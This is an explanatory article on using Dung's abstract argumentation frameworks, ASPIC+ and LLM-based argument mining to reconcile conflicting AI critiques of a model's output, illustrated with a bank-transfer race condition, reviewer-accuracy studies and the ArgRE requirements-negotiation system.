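# Argumentation frameworks for reconciling conflicting AI critiques of a model's output

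## Conflicting critiques and conclusions that can be overturned

An argumentation framework is a mathematical model of a dispute, consisting of a set of arguments and a record of which ones attack which. Phan Minh Dung (1995) introduced it in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* to study how people decide what to accept when any argument may meet a counterargument, and gave exact rules for working out which arguments survive. The framework is now relevant to AI developers, who often ask several AI models to check another model's work and need a way to decide which objections to believe when they conflict.

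A critic here is an AI model instructed to find faults in an output or to assess objections to it. The judged model is the system that produced the output. The output may be a program, a proof or a hardware design, but much of the evidence on how well critics perform comes from AI reviews of scientific papers, which can be compared with human reviews.

Developers use several critics because a single reader misses a great deal. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026), a study of overlap between reviews of the same paper, cites an analysis of Nature-family journals in which 25.8% of one reviewer's criticisms matched another's. Developers can also vary AI critics by giving them different instructions. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) describes a system that runs five "skeptics" on a paper. All five are the same model, but each is prompted to look for only one kind of fault: scope, methodology, theory, reproducibility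 or fairness. When the developers replaced the five with one general-purpose skeptic, about 93% of its objections concerned methodology, and the share of known limitations that the system found fell from 36.1% to 7.6%. Part of that fall occurred because one skeptic returns fewer objections than five. But removing any single specialist also lowered that share by 1.8 to 7.6 percentage points, and pooling the five-skeptic system's results with those of two simpler prompting methods found 40 known limitations, compared with 22 for the best method alone.

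The variety among AI critiques is limited, so critics may share errors as well as insights. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, pairs of reviews of the same paper overlapped more when both were flagged as machine-written than when neither was, by 4.5 percentage points at the most recent editions of the ICLR conference.

The most obvious conflict between critics is when one passes an output and another rejects it. A rejection alone is weak evidence that the output is wrong. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested twelve models on hardware designs in register-transfer-level code, using matched pairs and simulation-confirmed bugs. The models rarely missed a bug, but they routinely rejected correct designs. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models also frequently judged correct code in ordinary software as failing its requirements.

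Critics also dispute one another's factual claims. Suppose one critic reports that a paper omits an important comparison, but the comparison is in a supplementary table. A second critic who has read the table contradicts the first, even if they have no opinion of the paper. *RTLReviewBench* found that some correct verdicts rest on false claims, so agreement on a verdict can hide this kind of conflict.

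Critics may also accept the same facts but disagree about whether they matter. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) found that recent models draw most of their criticism of a paper from its appendix, whereas human reviewers weigh the appendix and main text differently. The human and machine reviews came from different papers and years, so the comparison is rough. In *Tree-of-Concerns*, a final review step re-examined 908 objections that had survived debate and lowered the severity of 155 (17.1%).

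### How often critics are right

*PRISM* (Loc, Viet and colleagues, 2026) compared five automated reviewing systems with human reviewers on 600 papers, 200 from each of three machine-learning conferences. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, split the reviews into separate objections and grouped the duplicates. It then checked each objection against the paper and discarded those it judged invented, mistaken or unreasonable. It graded the rest as critical if fixing them would require new experiments, a revised proof or a change to the core claims, and as minor if editing would be enough. The remaining objections, from both human and automated reviewers, formed the reference list of real flaws for each paper. The table shows the share of that list that each reviewer found, averaged over the three conferences.

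| Reviewer | Critical flaws found | Minor flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 31.1% | 25.3% |
| Reviewer2 | 64.4% | 47.0% |
| DeepReview | 34.9% | 23.1% |
| TreeReview | 24.5% | 31.6% |
| CycleReviewer | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| SEA | 19.7% | 20.8% |

Reviewer2 found about twice as many critical flaws as the human reviewers did, while three of the other four systems found fewer. Its lead is partly due to the number of objections it raises. The reference list contains only flaws that some reviewer raised, so a system that raises many objections finds more of the listed flaws and also adds more flaws to the list.

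About 3.6% of Reviewer2's objections were invented, compared with 16.2% of CycleReviewer's. Loc and colleagues add that no reviewer, human or machine, invented a critical flaw, but this may be partly because the grading model was instructed to grade severity only for valid flaws. When fifteen senior researchers repeated the grading on 25 papers, they agreed with the model about validity in 78.2% of cases, so the disagreement rate of 21.8% was higher than either invention rate. Agreement on severity was weaker still, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.33, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Careful judges can therefore disagree about whether an objection matters even when they have the same paper and the same written criteria.

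Human reviewers found significantly more critical flaws in papers that the conferences went on to reject, but none of the five automated systems showed a significant difference. Reviewer2's gap was larger than the human one but too noisy to be statistically significant. These results are a reason for caution about counting the objections that automated systems raise. The systems date from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may do better.

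*Tree-of-Concerns* examines critics' apparent mistakes more closely. Its benchmark contains 1,905 limitations of 414 papers, taken from peer reviews and later papers citing the work, excluding any the original authors had already conceded. Each skeptic must support an objection with a quotation. An "advocate" model then answers on the paper's behalf, the skeptic revises or withdraws the objection, and a moderator rules. On 100 test papers, 40.3% of the objections that remained after this process matched a limitation in the benchmark.

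That does not make the other 60% false. The developers sorted 100 unmatched objections by hand:

- 40 named a real limitation, but more narrowly than the benchmark did.
- 27 were plausible faults that no reviewer or citing paper had recorded.
- 20 repeated something the paper already admitted.
- 13 were wrong. Some cited dataset statistics that the paper does not contain, and others complained of missing comparisons that were in the supplementary tables.

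If the sample is typical, roughly 8% of the system's objections were plainly false. The developers classified their own system's output, and they warn of bias, especially in the "plausible" group. They also take the final review step's low rejection rate (two out of 908) as a sign that the earlier debate had already removed the bad objections. But the 13 false objections had passed both the debate and the review, which casts doubt on that interpretation.

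Critics also miss some of the same flaws, and no procedure for weighing objections can account for a flaw that no critic raised. The developers examined 50 limitations that none of their methods found. Of these, 21 required knowledge of later work, 15 required an inference across three or more sections of the paper, and 14 depended on fine statistical points.

### Reasoning that new information can undo

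Someone who accepts a critic's objection reasons roughly that the critic is usually right about such things and has reported a fault, so there is a fault. This inference is reasonable but can fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* calls such reasoning "defeasible", meaning that the argument is "rationally compelling but not deductively valid".

In a valid deduction, true premises guarantee a true conclusion. If every function in a file takes a lock, and this function is in the file, then this function takes a lock. Anyone who doubts the conclusion has to reject a premise, because adding premises never removes a conclusion. Logicians call this property monotonicity, and defeasible reasoning lacks it. Prakken (2018), in *Argument*, gives the example of Peter, a professor of economics, who says that lower taxes increase productivity. Experts are usually right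 within their field, so a listener concludes that Peter's claim is true. Then the listener learns that Peter has political ambitions, and believes that people with such ambitions are often unreliable about taxes. The listener now has to withdraw the conclusion, although every original premise remains true, including that Peter is a professor of economics and that he made the claim.

The listener may still have reasoned well the first time. The philosopher John Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, points out that many familiar kinds of reasoning clearly justify their conclusions without being deductively valid. His first example is perception, as when a person believes that a wall is grey because it looks grey. Pollock called the considerations that overturn such conclusions defeaters. He distinguished rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think the conclusion false, from undercutting defeaters,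 which are reasons to doubt that the grounds support it.

Toni, Polberg, Booth and colleagues (2022), in the preface to *Computational Models of Argument*, trace the modern field from Pollock's 1987 work to Dung's 1995 framework. Pollock asked when a single reasoner should withdraw a belief. Dung's framework extends readily to a dispute among several parties because its mathematics does not depend on who put forward which argument.

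### A dispute about a bank transfer

A model writes a function that moves money between bank accounts and claims that the function is safe when two requests arrive at once. We call this claim O.

Critic 1 objects that both requests can read the balance before either writes the new one (argument A). If the account holds £100 and each request is for £80, both can read £100 and be approved, so £160 leaves the account.

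Critic 2 replies (argument B) that the code calling the function holds a lock, which makes the second request wait until the first releases it.

Critic 3 replies to Critic 2 that the code releases the lock before the write (argument C). The second request can then take the lock and read the old balance of £100 before the first has recorded its withdrawal.

A reader who follows the exchange in order has reason to accept O, then drop it, then restore it, then drop it again. Nobody retracts anything, and each change comes from added information, as with Peter and the taxes.

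Dung represents such an exchange as a pair, AF = (AR, attacks). AR is a set of arguments, and attacks is a set of ordered pairs of arguments, in which (X, Y) means that X attacks Y. For the bank transfer:

AR = {O, A, B, C}

attacks = {(A, O), (B, A), (C, B)}

Drawn as a graph, this is the chain C → B → A → O. Researchers call the framework abstract because the arguments have no inner structure at this level, and the mathematics would be the same if O were about tax policy.

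A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no member of the set attacks any member of the set. The sets {O, B}, {O, C} and {A, C} are conflict-free, but {O, A} is not. An argument that attacks itself cannot belong to any conflict-free set.

A set S *defends* an argument X if, for every argument Y that attacks X, some member of S attacks Y. (Dung calls X "acceptable with respect to" S.) Nothing attacks C, so any set defends it, even the empty one. The set {C} defends A, because A's only attacker is B and C attacks B. In Prakken's terms, C reinstates A. B could defend O against A, but nothing can defend B against C. So A and C are accepted together, and O is rejected. A chain this short needs no further rules, but graphs with loops do. The general rules return sets of jointly acceptable arguments, called extensions.

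Dung sums up the idea with an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best." Here, C has the last word because no argument attacks it, and it would still win if Critic 3 had written first.

A simpler procedure would take a majority vote. Critics 1 and 3 oppose the function and Critic 2 supports it, so O loses two to one. This matches the graph's result, but it ignores what the critics said about each other. Suppose Critic 3 had instead said that two simultaneous withdrawals could overdraw the account. This second attack on O depends on the same overlap between requests that A describes, so Critic 2's lock would answer both objections. With no objection to Critic 2's argument, O would stand, but the vote would still be two to one against it. Now suppose three more critics join the original three, and all repeat that the caller holds a lock. The vote becomes four to two in favour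 of the function, but C still attacks B however many critics repeat B, and money still goes missing.

Even a large number of agents can agree on a false claim. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports a case in which more than 80 AI agents, some of them explicitly told to attack the claim, unanimously agreed that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had a particular security flaw. A single empirical test showed that the flaw did not exist. A vote would have accepted the claim, and so would a graph of the agents' arguments if none of them contained a sound attack on it.

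This raises the questions of whether a graph of attacks can reconcile critics who disagree and how much its verdict is worth. On the first, Prakken notes that a logic of argument has to define how arguments are built, how they attack one another and how they can be defended, and that Dung's formalism covers only the last of these. In the bank example the attacks were given, but real critics write prose, and someone has to extract the attacks from it. On the second, O was rejected because nothing attacked C, but the graph contains only Critic 3's claim that the code releases the lock before the write, with no evidence that it does.

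## Kinds of attack and the inner structure of arguments

Dung's graphs use the same arrow for every attack, but the critics in the bank-transfer dispute attack in different ways. Critic 1 contradicts the model's claim. Critic 3 accepts Critic 2's observation that the calling code takes a lock, and disputes only that the lock protects the balance. Pollock distinguished these two kinds of attack in 1970 and later built a formal system around them. Prakken and Horty report in *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument* that he had the system in 1979 but did not publish it until 1987 because, by his own account, he was ignorant of AI and did not think anyone would be interested.

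### Rebutting and undercutting

*Justification and Defeat* (Pollock, 1994) calls defeasible reasons prima facie and deductive reasons conclusive. If P is a prima facie reason for Q, a rebutting defeater is a reason for denying Q, and an undercutting defeater is a reason for doubting that P wouldn't be true unless Q were true.

Pollock's standard example is an object that looks red, which is a prima facie reason to believe that it is red. The observer then learns that red lights are shining on it, and that red light can make things look red when they are not. The observer should stop drawing the inference, but has learned nothing that suggests another colour, because red objects look red in red light too, as Pollock (2001) points out in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*.

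Both kinds of defeater are common in critiques of AI output. Suppose a model reports that its date function handles leap years correctly, and offers as evidence a page of documentation and a passing test. A critic could make any of these objections:

- "The answer is wrong." The function gives February 2028 only 28 days. This is a rebutting defeater.
- "The cited source does not show this." The documentation describes a different version of the library. This is an undercutting defeater.
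- "The test would pass either way." The only date in the test is in July. This is also an undercutting defeater, and it fits Pollock's definition almost word for word, because the test would pass even if the function were wrong.

The developer needs to fix a bug after the first objection but needs better evidence after either of the last two, because the function may still be correct.

A critic can also undercut another critic by attacking their competence. In Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning*, an ornithologist called Herbert says that not all swans are white, and Simon, who is very reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. Simon gives a reason not to rely on Herbert's word, but no reason to doubt that Herbert made the claim or to think it false, since an incompetent person can be right by accident. Similarly, a critic who discredits an objection to an output removes a reason to reject the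 output but adds no reason to accept it.

Pollock notes that rebutting is symmetrical and undercutting is not. If one argument concludes Q and another concludes not-Q, each is a reason against the other. Simon's remark undercuts Herbert's testimony about swans, but not vice versa. Two arguments can still undercut each other, as when Smith and Jones each call the other untrustworthy. Pollock concludes that a listener should then believe neither accusation.

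Other researchers proposed another kind of defeater, in which an argument based on more information defeats one based on less. Pollock replies that every convincing example is an undercutting defeater for some special kind of inference, usually a statistical one. If most Fs are Gs, learning that something is an F is a reason to believe that it is a G. That reason fails if the thing is also an H and the proportion of Gs differs among Fs that are Hs. For example, a critic may usually be right about missing comparisons but unreliable when a paper has a long supplement. Learning that a paper has a long supplement undercuts the inference from the critic's general record.

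### How ASPIC+ builds arguments

ASPIC+ is a framework for writing out the inner structure of arguments, and it grew out of a European research project called ASPIC. As Prakken describes it, the user supplies a logical language, premises and two kinds of rules. A strict rule, written φ₁, …, φₙ → ψ, means that anyone who accepts everything on the left must accept ψ. A defeasible rule, written φ₁, …, φₙ ⇒ ψ, means that they must accept ψ unless there is a good reason not to. Each defeasible rule r has a name, n(r), which is a sentence stating that the rule applies. Premises are either axioms, which nobody can attack, or ordinary premises, which are open to attack.

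Any premise is an argument for itself. If A₁, …, Aₙ are arguments and a rule leads from their conclusions to ψ, then joining them with that rule gives an argument for ψ. Its subarguments are A₁, …, Aₙ and all of their subarguments.

An argument X can then attack an argument Y in three ways:

- X *undermines* Y if X's conclusion contradicts an ordinary premise of Y.
- X *rebuts* Y if X's conclusion contradicts the conclusion of a defeasible step in Y.
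- X *undercuts* Y if X's conclusion is the negation of n(r), where r is a defeasible rule used in Y.

Attacks on premises are an addition to Pollock's system, which has none. No kind of attack can target a strict step, so someone who disputes its conclusion has to attack something earlier in the argument.

To write the bank-transfer dispute this way, O needs a ground, and the only one available is the model's own report. The arguments are:

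O₁: the model reports that the function is safe
O₂: O₁ ⇒ the function is safe

A₁: the function itself takes no lock
A₂: A₁ ⇒ both requests can read the old balance
A₃: A₂ → the function is not safe

B₁: the calling code takes a lock
B₂: B₁ ⇒ the rule leading from A₁ to A₂ does not apply here

C₁: the calling code releases the lock before the write
C₂: C₁ ⇒ the rule leading from B₁ to B₂ does not apply here

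The step to A₃ is strict because a function that lets two requests spend the same £100 is unsafe by definition.

| Attack | Kind | What the attacker can still accept |
|---|---|---|
| A on O | Rebutting: A₃ contradicts O₂ | The model reported that the function is safe |
| B on A | Undercutting: B₂ blocks the step from A₁ to A₂ | The function itself takes no lock |
| C on B | Undercutting: C₂ blocks the step from B₁ to B₂ | The calling code takes a lock |

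This classification depends on how one reads the critics' words. If Critic 2 meant that the two requests cannot overlap, B and A₂ rebut each other. If Critic 2 meant that the caller holds the lock until the write is finished, C undermines a premise of B. The person or language model extracting the attacks has to choose between these readings.

### When an attack succeeds

Two arguments that rebut each other are deadlocked unless one is stronger. ASPIC+ therefore distinguishes an attack from a defeat, which is an attack that succeeds. X defeats Y if either of these holds:

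- X undercuts Y.
- X rebuts or undermines Y at some subargument Y′, and X is not weaker than Y′.

An attack succeeds when the two arguments are equally strong, so two such arguments that rebut each other also defeat each other. These defeats become the arrows in Dung's graph.

ASPIC+ takes the ranking of arguments as given. Prakken notes that the ranking can be based on, among other things, the reliability of sources or the statistical strength of generalisations, and that people can argue about the ranking itself. A developer using AI critics might rank an objection that comes with a failing test above one based on reading the code.

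An argument with several steps also needs an overall strength. *Rationality Postulates* (Caminada, 2017) describes two common ways to determine it. The weakest-link method considers all the defeasible rules in an argument, while the last-link method considers only the last ones. Suppose a critic notices that a paper's main text does not mention an important comparison. The critic infers that the paper omits the comparison, which is a weak inference, and then that the paper has a serious flaw, which is a strong one. The argument is strong by the last-link method but weak by the weakest-link method. Prakken considers the last-link method suitable for reasoning with legal rules. For beliefs, Pollock defends a weakest-link principle, under which an argument is only as strong as its weakest premise or step. This principle seems better for a critic's factual claims, since a strong final step cannot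 make up for a doubtful observation.

It also matters which two arguments are compared. Prakken, in *Some reflections on two current trends in formal argumentation*, gives a counterexample in symbols to the practice of ranking whole arguments and then deleting arrows. The missing comparison can serve as an illustration:

M₁: the main text does not mention the comparison
M₂: M₁ ⇒ the paper omits the comparison
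M₃: M₂ ⇒ the paper has a serious flaw

T₁: a table in the supplement appears to report the comparison
T₂: T₁ ⇒ the paper includes the comparison

Suppose the rule behind M₂ is the weakest, the rule behind T₂ is stronger, and the rule behind M₃ is the strongest. The last-link method then ranks M₂ below T₂ and T₂ below M₃. T₂ attacks M₂, and also M₃, because M₃ contains M₂. A program that stores only the arrows and the ranking will keep the attack on M₂ and delete the attack on M₃. It then accepts that the paper has a serious flaw while rejecting the only ground for saying so. ASPIC+ compares T₂ with M₂ in both cases, because the conflict is at M₂, and so rejects M₃ as well. Prakken finds the same failure in an example where every rule is strict and strength depends on the premises, so the last-link method is not the cause.

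In ASPIC+, undercutting requires no such comparison. An undercutter is an argument that an exception to a rule holds, and the rule does not apply in that case, however reliable it is elsewhere. For example, an object's red appearance may be excellent evidence in daylight that it is red, but not under a red lamp.

Prakken and Horty report that in Pollock's later systems, a defeater of either kind succeeds only if it is at least as strong as its target. This difference from ASPIC+ matters when critics vary in quality. Suppose an unreliable critic guesses that a test would pass whether or not the output is correct. In ASPIC+, that guess defeats the inference from the test, however good the test is, until someone attacks the guess itself. Under Pollock's later rule, the guess could be too weak to succeed. A developer who uses ASPIC+ with weak critics therefore needs to check undercutting objections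 carefully, because the ranking does not block them.

### Contradictions from acceptable arguments

Rules that evaluate arguments one at a time can accept a set of conclusions that cannot all be true. Caminada and Amgoud (2007), in *On the evaluation of argumentation formalisms*, illustrate this with a man called John, and Caminada later works through the case in full. John wears a ring, and people who wear a ring are usually married. John is also a regular at nightclubs, and regulars are usually bachelors. By definition, a married person has a spouse and a bachelor does not. This gives six arguments:

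J₁: John wears a ring
J₂: John is a regular at nightclubs
J₃: J₁ ⇒ John is married
J₄: J₂ ⇒ John is a bachelor
J₅: J₃ → John has a spouse
J₆: J₄ → John does not have a spouse

Under the ASPIC+ definition of rebutting, none of these arguments attacks another. J₅ and J₆ contradict each other, but both end in strict steps, which no argument can attack. "Married" and "bachelor" are different statements in the formal language, but not contradictory ones. All six arguments are accepted, so the conclusions include both that John has a spouse and that he does not.

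A looser definition lets an argument rebut any conclusion that rests on at least one defeasible step. J₅ and J₆ then attack each other, and a cautious reasoner accepts neither. But nothing attacks J₃ or J₄, so the reasoner still accepts both that John is married and that he is a bachelor, which contradict each other by definition.

Caminada and Amgoud proposed requirements called rationality postulates to rule out such results. Let S be the set of accepted conclusions, and let Cl(S) be the smallest set that contains S and everything the strict rules yield from its own members.

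- *Direct consistency*: S never contains both a statement and its negation.
- *Closure*: Cl(S) = S, so anyone who accepts the left side of a strict rule also accepts the right side.
- *Indirect consistency*: Cl(S) never contains both a statement and its negation.

The looser definition satisfies the first postulate in John's case but violates the other two. Caminada and Amgoud found violations in four published systems, including the ASPIC project's first version and an earlier system by Prakken and Giovanni Sartor.

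One repair is to add the contrapositive of each strict rule. The new rules are that a person without a spouse is not married and that a person with a spouse is not a bachelor. J₅ then extends to an argument that John is not a bachelor, which rebuts J₄, and J₆ extends to an argument that he is not married, which rebuts J₃. A cautious reasoner now accepts only the facts about the ring and the nightclubs. A bolder one may also accept either that John is married or that he is a bachelor, and both choices are consistent. Prakken reports proofs that ASPIC+ satisfies the postulates under conditions of this kind.

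The same repair affects the bank transfer. If two requests reading the old balance make the function unsafe, then a safe function does not let both requests read it. The model's side gains a new argument:

O₃: O₂ → the two requests cannot both read the old balance

O₃ rebuts A₂, so A and O now attack each other. If Critic 1's analysis of the code outranks the model's report, O₃'s attack fails and O is rejected, as before. If the two are equally strong, C still removes B, but A and O are deadlocked. The one-way arrow from A to O therefore relied on an unstated judgment that the critic's analysis outranks the model's report.

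Caminada mentions an objection to strict rules, that every rule has exceptions if one digs deep enough. He answers that a strict rule is one whose exceptions lie outside the matter under discussion. For example, a budget that covers only two of three products rules out getting all three. Stealing the third would be an exception, but a meeting at work doesn't need to consider it.

### What a bare arrow leaves out

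Leaving out all this structure keeps the computation simple, since a program needs only the arguments and the arrows. It also makes the results general. Prakken and de Winter, in *Abstraction in Argumentation*, credit abstract frameworks with letting researchers compare many logics as variations on a few notions and prove results for whole classes of systems at once. Caminada adds that Dung's arguments are abstract but not atomic, meaning they have an inner structure that the evaluation ignores.

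Prakken and de Winter object to researchers drawing an argument graph directly from an example in ordinary language, with no theory of what the arguments contain or why they conflict. The resulting graph is ad hoc, so conclusions drawn from it may not hold elsewhere.

One of their examples is a conversation about a hike. Tom says they have time, so they should go. Ben replies that it is cloudy, clouds are a sign of rain, and they should cancel. Tom answers that the clouds are only early mist and the day will be sunny. Dan says the clouds are not mist but will not grow, so it will stay dry and the hike can go ahead. Two earlier researchers, Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex, drew this as a chain in which Dan's argument attacks Tom's second, Tom's second attacks Ben's, and Ben's attacks Tom's first. The chain has the same shape as C → B → A → O. It puts Dan on the side against the hike, although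 he favours going. Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex concluded that Dung's framework could not represent support between arguments. When they added support arrows, the hike was accepted.

Prakken and de Winter rebuilt the example in ASPIC+ and obtained a different graph. The real conflict is over whether the day will be rainy, sunny, or cloudy but dry. The conversation doesn't settle this, so going and cancelling are both defensible, but neither is established. Dan's argument no longer counts against Tom's first one, so the example gives no reason to add support arrows.

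Prakken and de Winter make a similar criticism of a medical example by Anthony Hunter. One argument is that a patient has a cold, based on the patient's symptoms, and Hunter gives it a probability of 0.9. The other is that influenza is a possible diagnosis because it is currently common, and he gives it a probability of 0.1. In Hunter's graph the second attacks the first, with no attack in return. Prakken and de Winter tried several ways of writing out the two arguments and found none that justified both the graph and the probabilities. If the second argument undercuts the first, the attack in the graph is right but the probabilities are not, because Hunter defines an argument's probability as the probability that its premises are true, and here all the premises are certain. If both arguments rest on statistics, the same statistics support a third argument, that 90% of such patients do not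 have influenza, which defeats the second.

Even a correct graph can mislead a reader about how many disputes there are. Prakken (2013), in *Relating ways to instantiate abstract argumentation frameworks*, describes a malpractice case in which a patient was injured during an appendix operation. The patient argues that such operations are not risky, so the injury shows negligence and the doctor owes compensation. The doctor argues that a test found bad circulation, which makes an operation risky. A second test found normal circulation. Written out in ASPIC+, the case has ten arguments and seven attacks, but only four attacks are direct. The other three repeat a direct attack further along the same line of reasoning. For example, the argument that the operation was risky attacks the claim that it was not, and so also attacks the conclusions about negligence and compensation. Someone looking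 at the bare graph might try to settle seven disputes when there are only two, one over whether the operation was risky and the other over which test to believe.

For AI critiques, an arrow also omits whether an objection denies the model's answer or only removes a reason for believing it. In the leap-year example, a graph would use the same arrow for an objection about a demonstrated bug and one about a useless test. The arrow doesn't show whether the attack succeeded only because someone ranked one critic above another, or whether the attacking argument could itself be attacked. An objection that follows strictly from axioms cannot be attacked, but one based on a critic's impression may stand only because nobody has answered it yet.

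Prakken and de Winter point out that in real applications the original arguments are always available, so a user who looks only at the graph chooses to ignore information. A developer can keep each critic's text attached to its node and record which step of the target argument each attack hits.

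## Turning critics' text into a graph of attacks

Before applying any of these rules to real critiques, a developer has to extract the arguments and attacks from the prose, which researchers call argument mining. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) divides this task into four problems: cutting the text into segments, classifying each segment (as a claim or a premise, for instance), finding which segments are related, and deciding whether each relation is an attack or a support. The developer also has to merge duplicate arguments where critics repeat one another.

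### From prose to arrows

The developer has to split each critique into single claims. Suppose Critic 2 writes, "The function takes no lock of its own, but the caller holds one, and the variable names are confusing." Critic 2 concedes a fact, makes an argument and complains about style, but only the argument attacks Critic 1's objection. If the developer keeps the sentence whole, a reply that defends the variable names will count as an attack on the argument about the lock.

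Each claim then has to make sense on its own, because the later steps compare claims out of context. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite each claim, replacing pronouns and filling in missing words. For example, "It lets go too early" might become "The calling code releases the lock before the function writes the balance."

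Duplicates can distort the graph. If a fourth critic rewords Critic 1's objection and the developer keeps it as a separate argument A′, Critic 2's reply needs an arrow to A′ as well as to A. Without that arrow, A′ goes unanswered, which is enough to reject O. Merging too much can also distort the graph. "The function takes no lock" (A) and "the caller releases the lock early" (C) both concern missing protection, and a careless merge could join them. The merged argument would attack B because C did, and B would attack it because B attacked A. With the two deadlocked, a cautious reader could no longer reject O, even though the critics' text has not changed.

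A labeller, usually a language model, then labels each pair of claims as attack, support or neither. In *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026) told their models to answer "attack" when one argument "directly contradicts, refutes, or undermines" the other. Dung's framework has no arrow for support, so the developer can either make a supporting claim a premise of the argument it supports, as in ASPIC+, or use an extended framework with both kinds of arrow.

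The order of each pair matters because B attacks A but A does not attack B. Baba and Chudziak (2026), in *From Argument Components to Graphs*, therefore label (X, Y) and (Y, X) separately. For n arguments that takes n(n − 1) labels, which is 12 for the four arguments in the bank transfer and 870 for thirty objections. They reduce the number by comparing only claims in the same paragraph. This suits the student essays they studied, but critics' disagreements are between claims in different documents. Pirozelli and colleagues instead start from the main conclusion, ask which claims support or attack it, and then ask the same about each claim they find. In the bank transfer, this search should lead from O to A, then to B, then to C.

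Because "undermines" is such a broad word, labellers may add extra arrows. C removes a defence of O, so a labeller could reasonably say that C attacks O. This makes no difference at first, since O is rejected anyway. But suppose another critic points out that the database refuses any write based on an outdated balance. This answers A, and the early release of the lock no longer matters. O should then be accepted, but the extra arrow from C would still cause it to be rejected.

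Whether an attack needs an arrow in return depends on whether it rebuts a statement or undercuts an inference. Pirozelli and colleagues ask a separate question about each attack to find out which it does.

Some systems restrict the direction of attacks in advance. Cunningham and colleagues let an argument from a speech attack only arguments from earlier speeches, so when two speakers contradict each other, only the later speaker's attack enters the graph. This may be reasonable in a parliament, where later speakers have heard earlier ones. But when critics work in parallel, a critique may come later only because it took longer to generate.

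The developer should also record who made each argument. Alfano and colleagues store this as a separate fact alongside the argument. Dung's rules don't use it, but without it nobody can tell whether five objections come from five critics or from one, or whether the judged model wrote the reply that defeated an objection to its own output.

### Attacks from fixed rules

Some arrows can come from the type of move a speaker makes, with no further judgement about content. Cheng, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ArgRE*, describe a system that works mainly this way. ArgRE drafts software requirements, such as how quickly a self-driving car must process its sensor data. Five AI agents, all running on the model gpt-4o-mini, each argue for one concern: safety, efficiency, energy use, security and privacy, or ethics and legal compliance. They negotiate in pairs for up to three rounds. A language model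 then sorts the moves in the log into proposals, critiques and refinements, which are revised proposals that respond to critiques. Three rules produce the attacks:

- A critique attacks the proposal it rejects.
- A refinement attacks the original proposal it replaces.
- A refinement attacks the critique it resolves.

Cheng and colleagues trace one negotiation in full. In simplified form, the arguments are:

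P₁: Safety proposes allowing 500 milliseconds to combine and verify sensor data
K₁: Efficiency objects that the planning cycle allows only 30
P₂: Safety proposes a 30-millisecond fast path, with a 500-millisecond check for anomalies
K₂: Efficiency wants the slow check to run in the background, and adds other conditions
P₃: Safety proposes a design that meets those conditions
E: Efficiency accepts the design

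The attacks are K₁ → P₁, P₂ → P₁, P₂ → K₁, K₂ → P₂, P₃ → P₂, P₃ → K₂ and E → K₁. Nothing attacks P₃ or E, so both are accepted. P₃ defeats P₂ and K₂, and E defeats K₁. P₂ and K₁ were the only attackers of P₁, so P₁ is accepted too. This means the 500-millisecond proposal that Safety abandoned in the second round is accepted alongside the design that replaced it.

Cheng and colleagues accept this result in their text, where they treat P₁ as a record of the original aim that a later step merges into P₃, but the caption to their diagram leaves P₁ out of the accepted set. P₁ is accepted because P₃ attacks only the version just before it, and adding an arrow from P₃ to P₁ would prevent this. Without such arrows, a model that revised its answer twice could have its first answer reinstated.

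The rule about resolved critiques is more worrying for anyone judging AI output, because it lets a refinement defeat the objection it answers. Suppose the model that wrote the bank-transfer function answers Critic 1 by adding a lock. If the language model reading the log classes this as a refinement that resolves the objection, the objection is defeated, even if the new lock is released before the write. Only a further critique can revive the objection, and there may be no round left for one, since ArgRE's negotiations usually ended because they reached the three-round limit, not because the wording had settled.

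Cheng and colleagues ran ArgRE on five projects, three times each. The average graph had 20.4 arguments and 9.2 attacks. About eight of those attacks (85%) were critiques attacking proposals, and fewer than one (6%) was a refinement attacking a critique. Most critiques stood because no refinement attacked them, so the worked example, with its two rounds of objection and reply, is unusual.

### The confidence threshold

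The three rules cannot detect a conflict between requirements from separate negotiations. ArgRE looks for those conflicts by having a language model compare the surviving arguments and state its confidence that they conflict. The system kept only conflicts with a confidence of at least 0.85. None met that threshold in the main experiment, so every attack came from the rules.

Cheng and colleagues then lowered the threshold, using one run per project. At 0.50, the model added 18 attacks in the self-driving project and 9 in a bookkeeping project. They say they chose 0.85 to favour precision, meaning that few of the attacks it lets through should be false. But they do not report how many of the 18 were real conflicts. Their manual check covered 20 pairs of arguments and confirmed only the rule-based attacks.

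Some evidence suggests that the strict threshold hid a real conflict. In a separate experiment, Cheng and colleagues added a round in which agents from different negotiations criticised each other's accepted proposals. In the self-driving project, the added round exposed a clash between the fast path and a limit on power use. The main experiment had recorded no conflicts of this kind.

Both changes also created cycles, in which a path of attacks leads from an argument back to itself. In the self-driving project, 32% of the arguments belonged to a cycle once the threshold fell to 0.50. With the extra round, an average of 25% of arguments did across projects. In ArgRE's graphs without cycles, cautious and bold rules for accepting arguments gave the same answer. With the extra round, the cautious rule (the grounded extension) accepted 9.6 arguments on average and the bolder one (a preferred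 extension) accepted 13.4. A setting in the labelling step can therefore determine whether the choice of rule affects the result.

### What the ratings of ArgRE measured

Three raters scored how well ArgRE justified its decisions, on a scale from 1 to 5. For 21 requirements that appeared both with and without the argument graph, the average scores were 4.32 with the graph and 3.07 without. Agreement between the raters was weak, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33 (which is read like Cohen's kappa).

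The comparison also favoured ArgRE, because raters saw its graph and a written trace of each decision but only the final list of requirements from the other version. ArgRE's higher scores are unsurprising, since only its decisions came with explanations. A fairer test would have compared the graph with a plain summary of the negotiation. ArgRE could also reconstruct a complete history for only 40.9% of the requirements it accepted.

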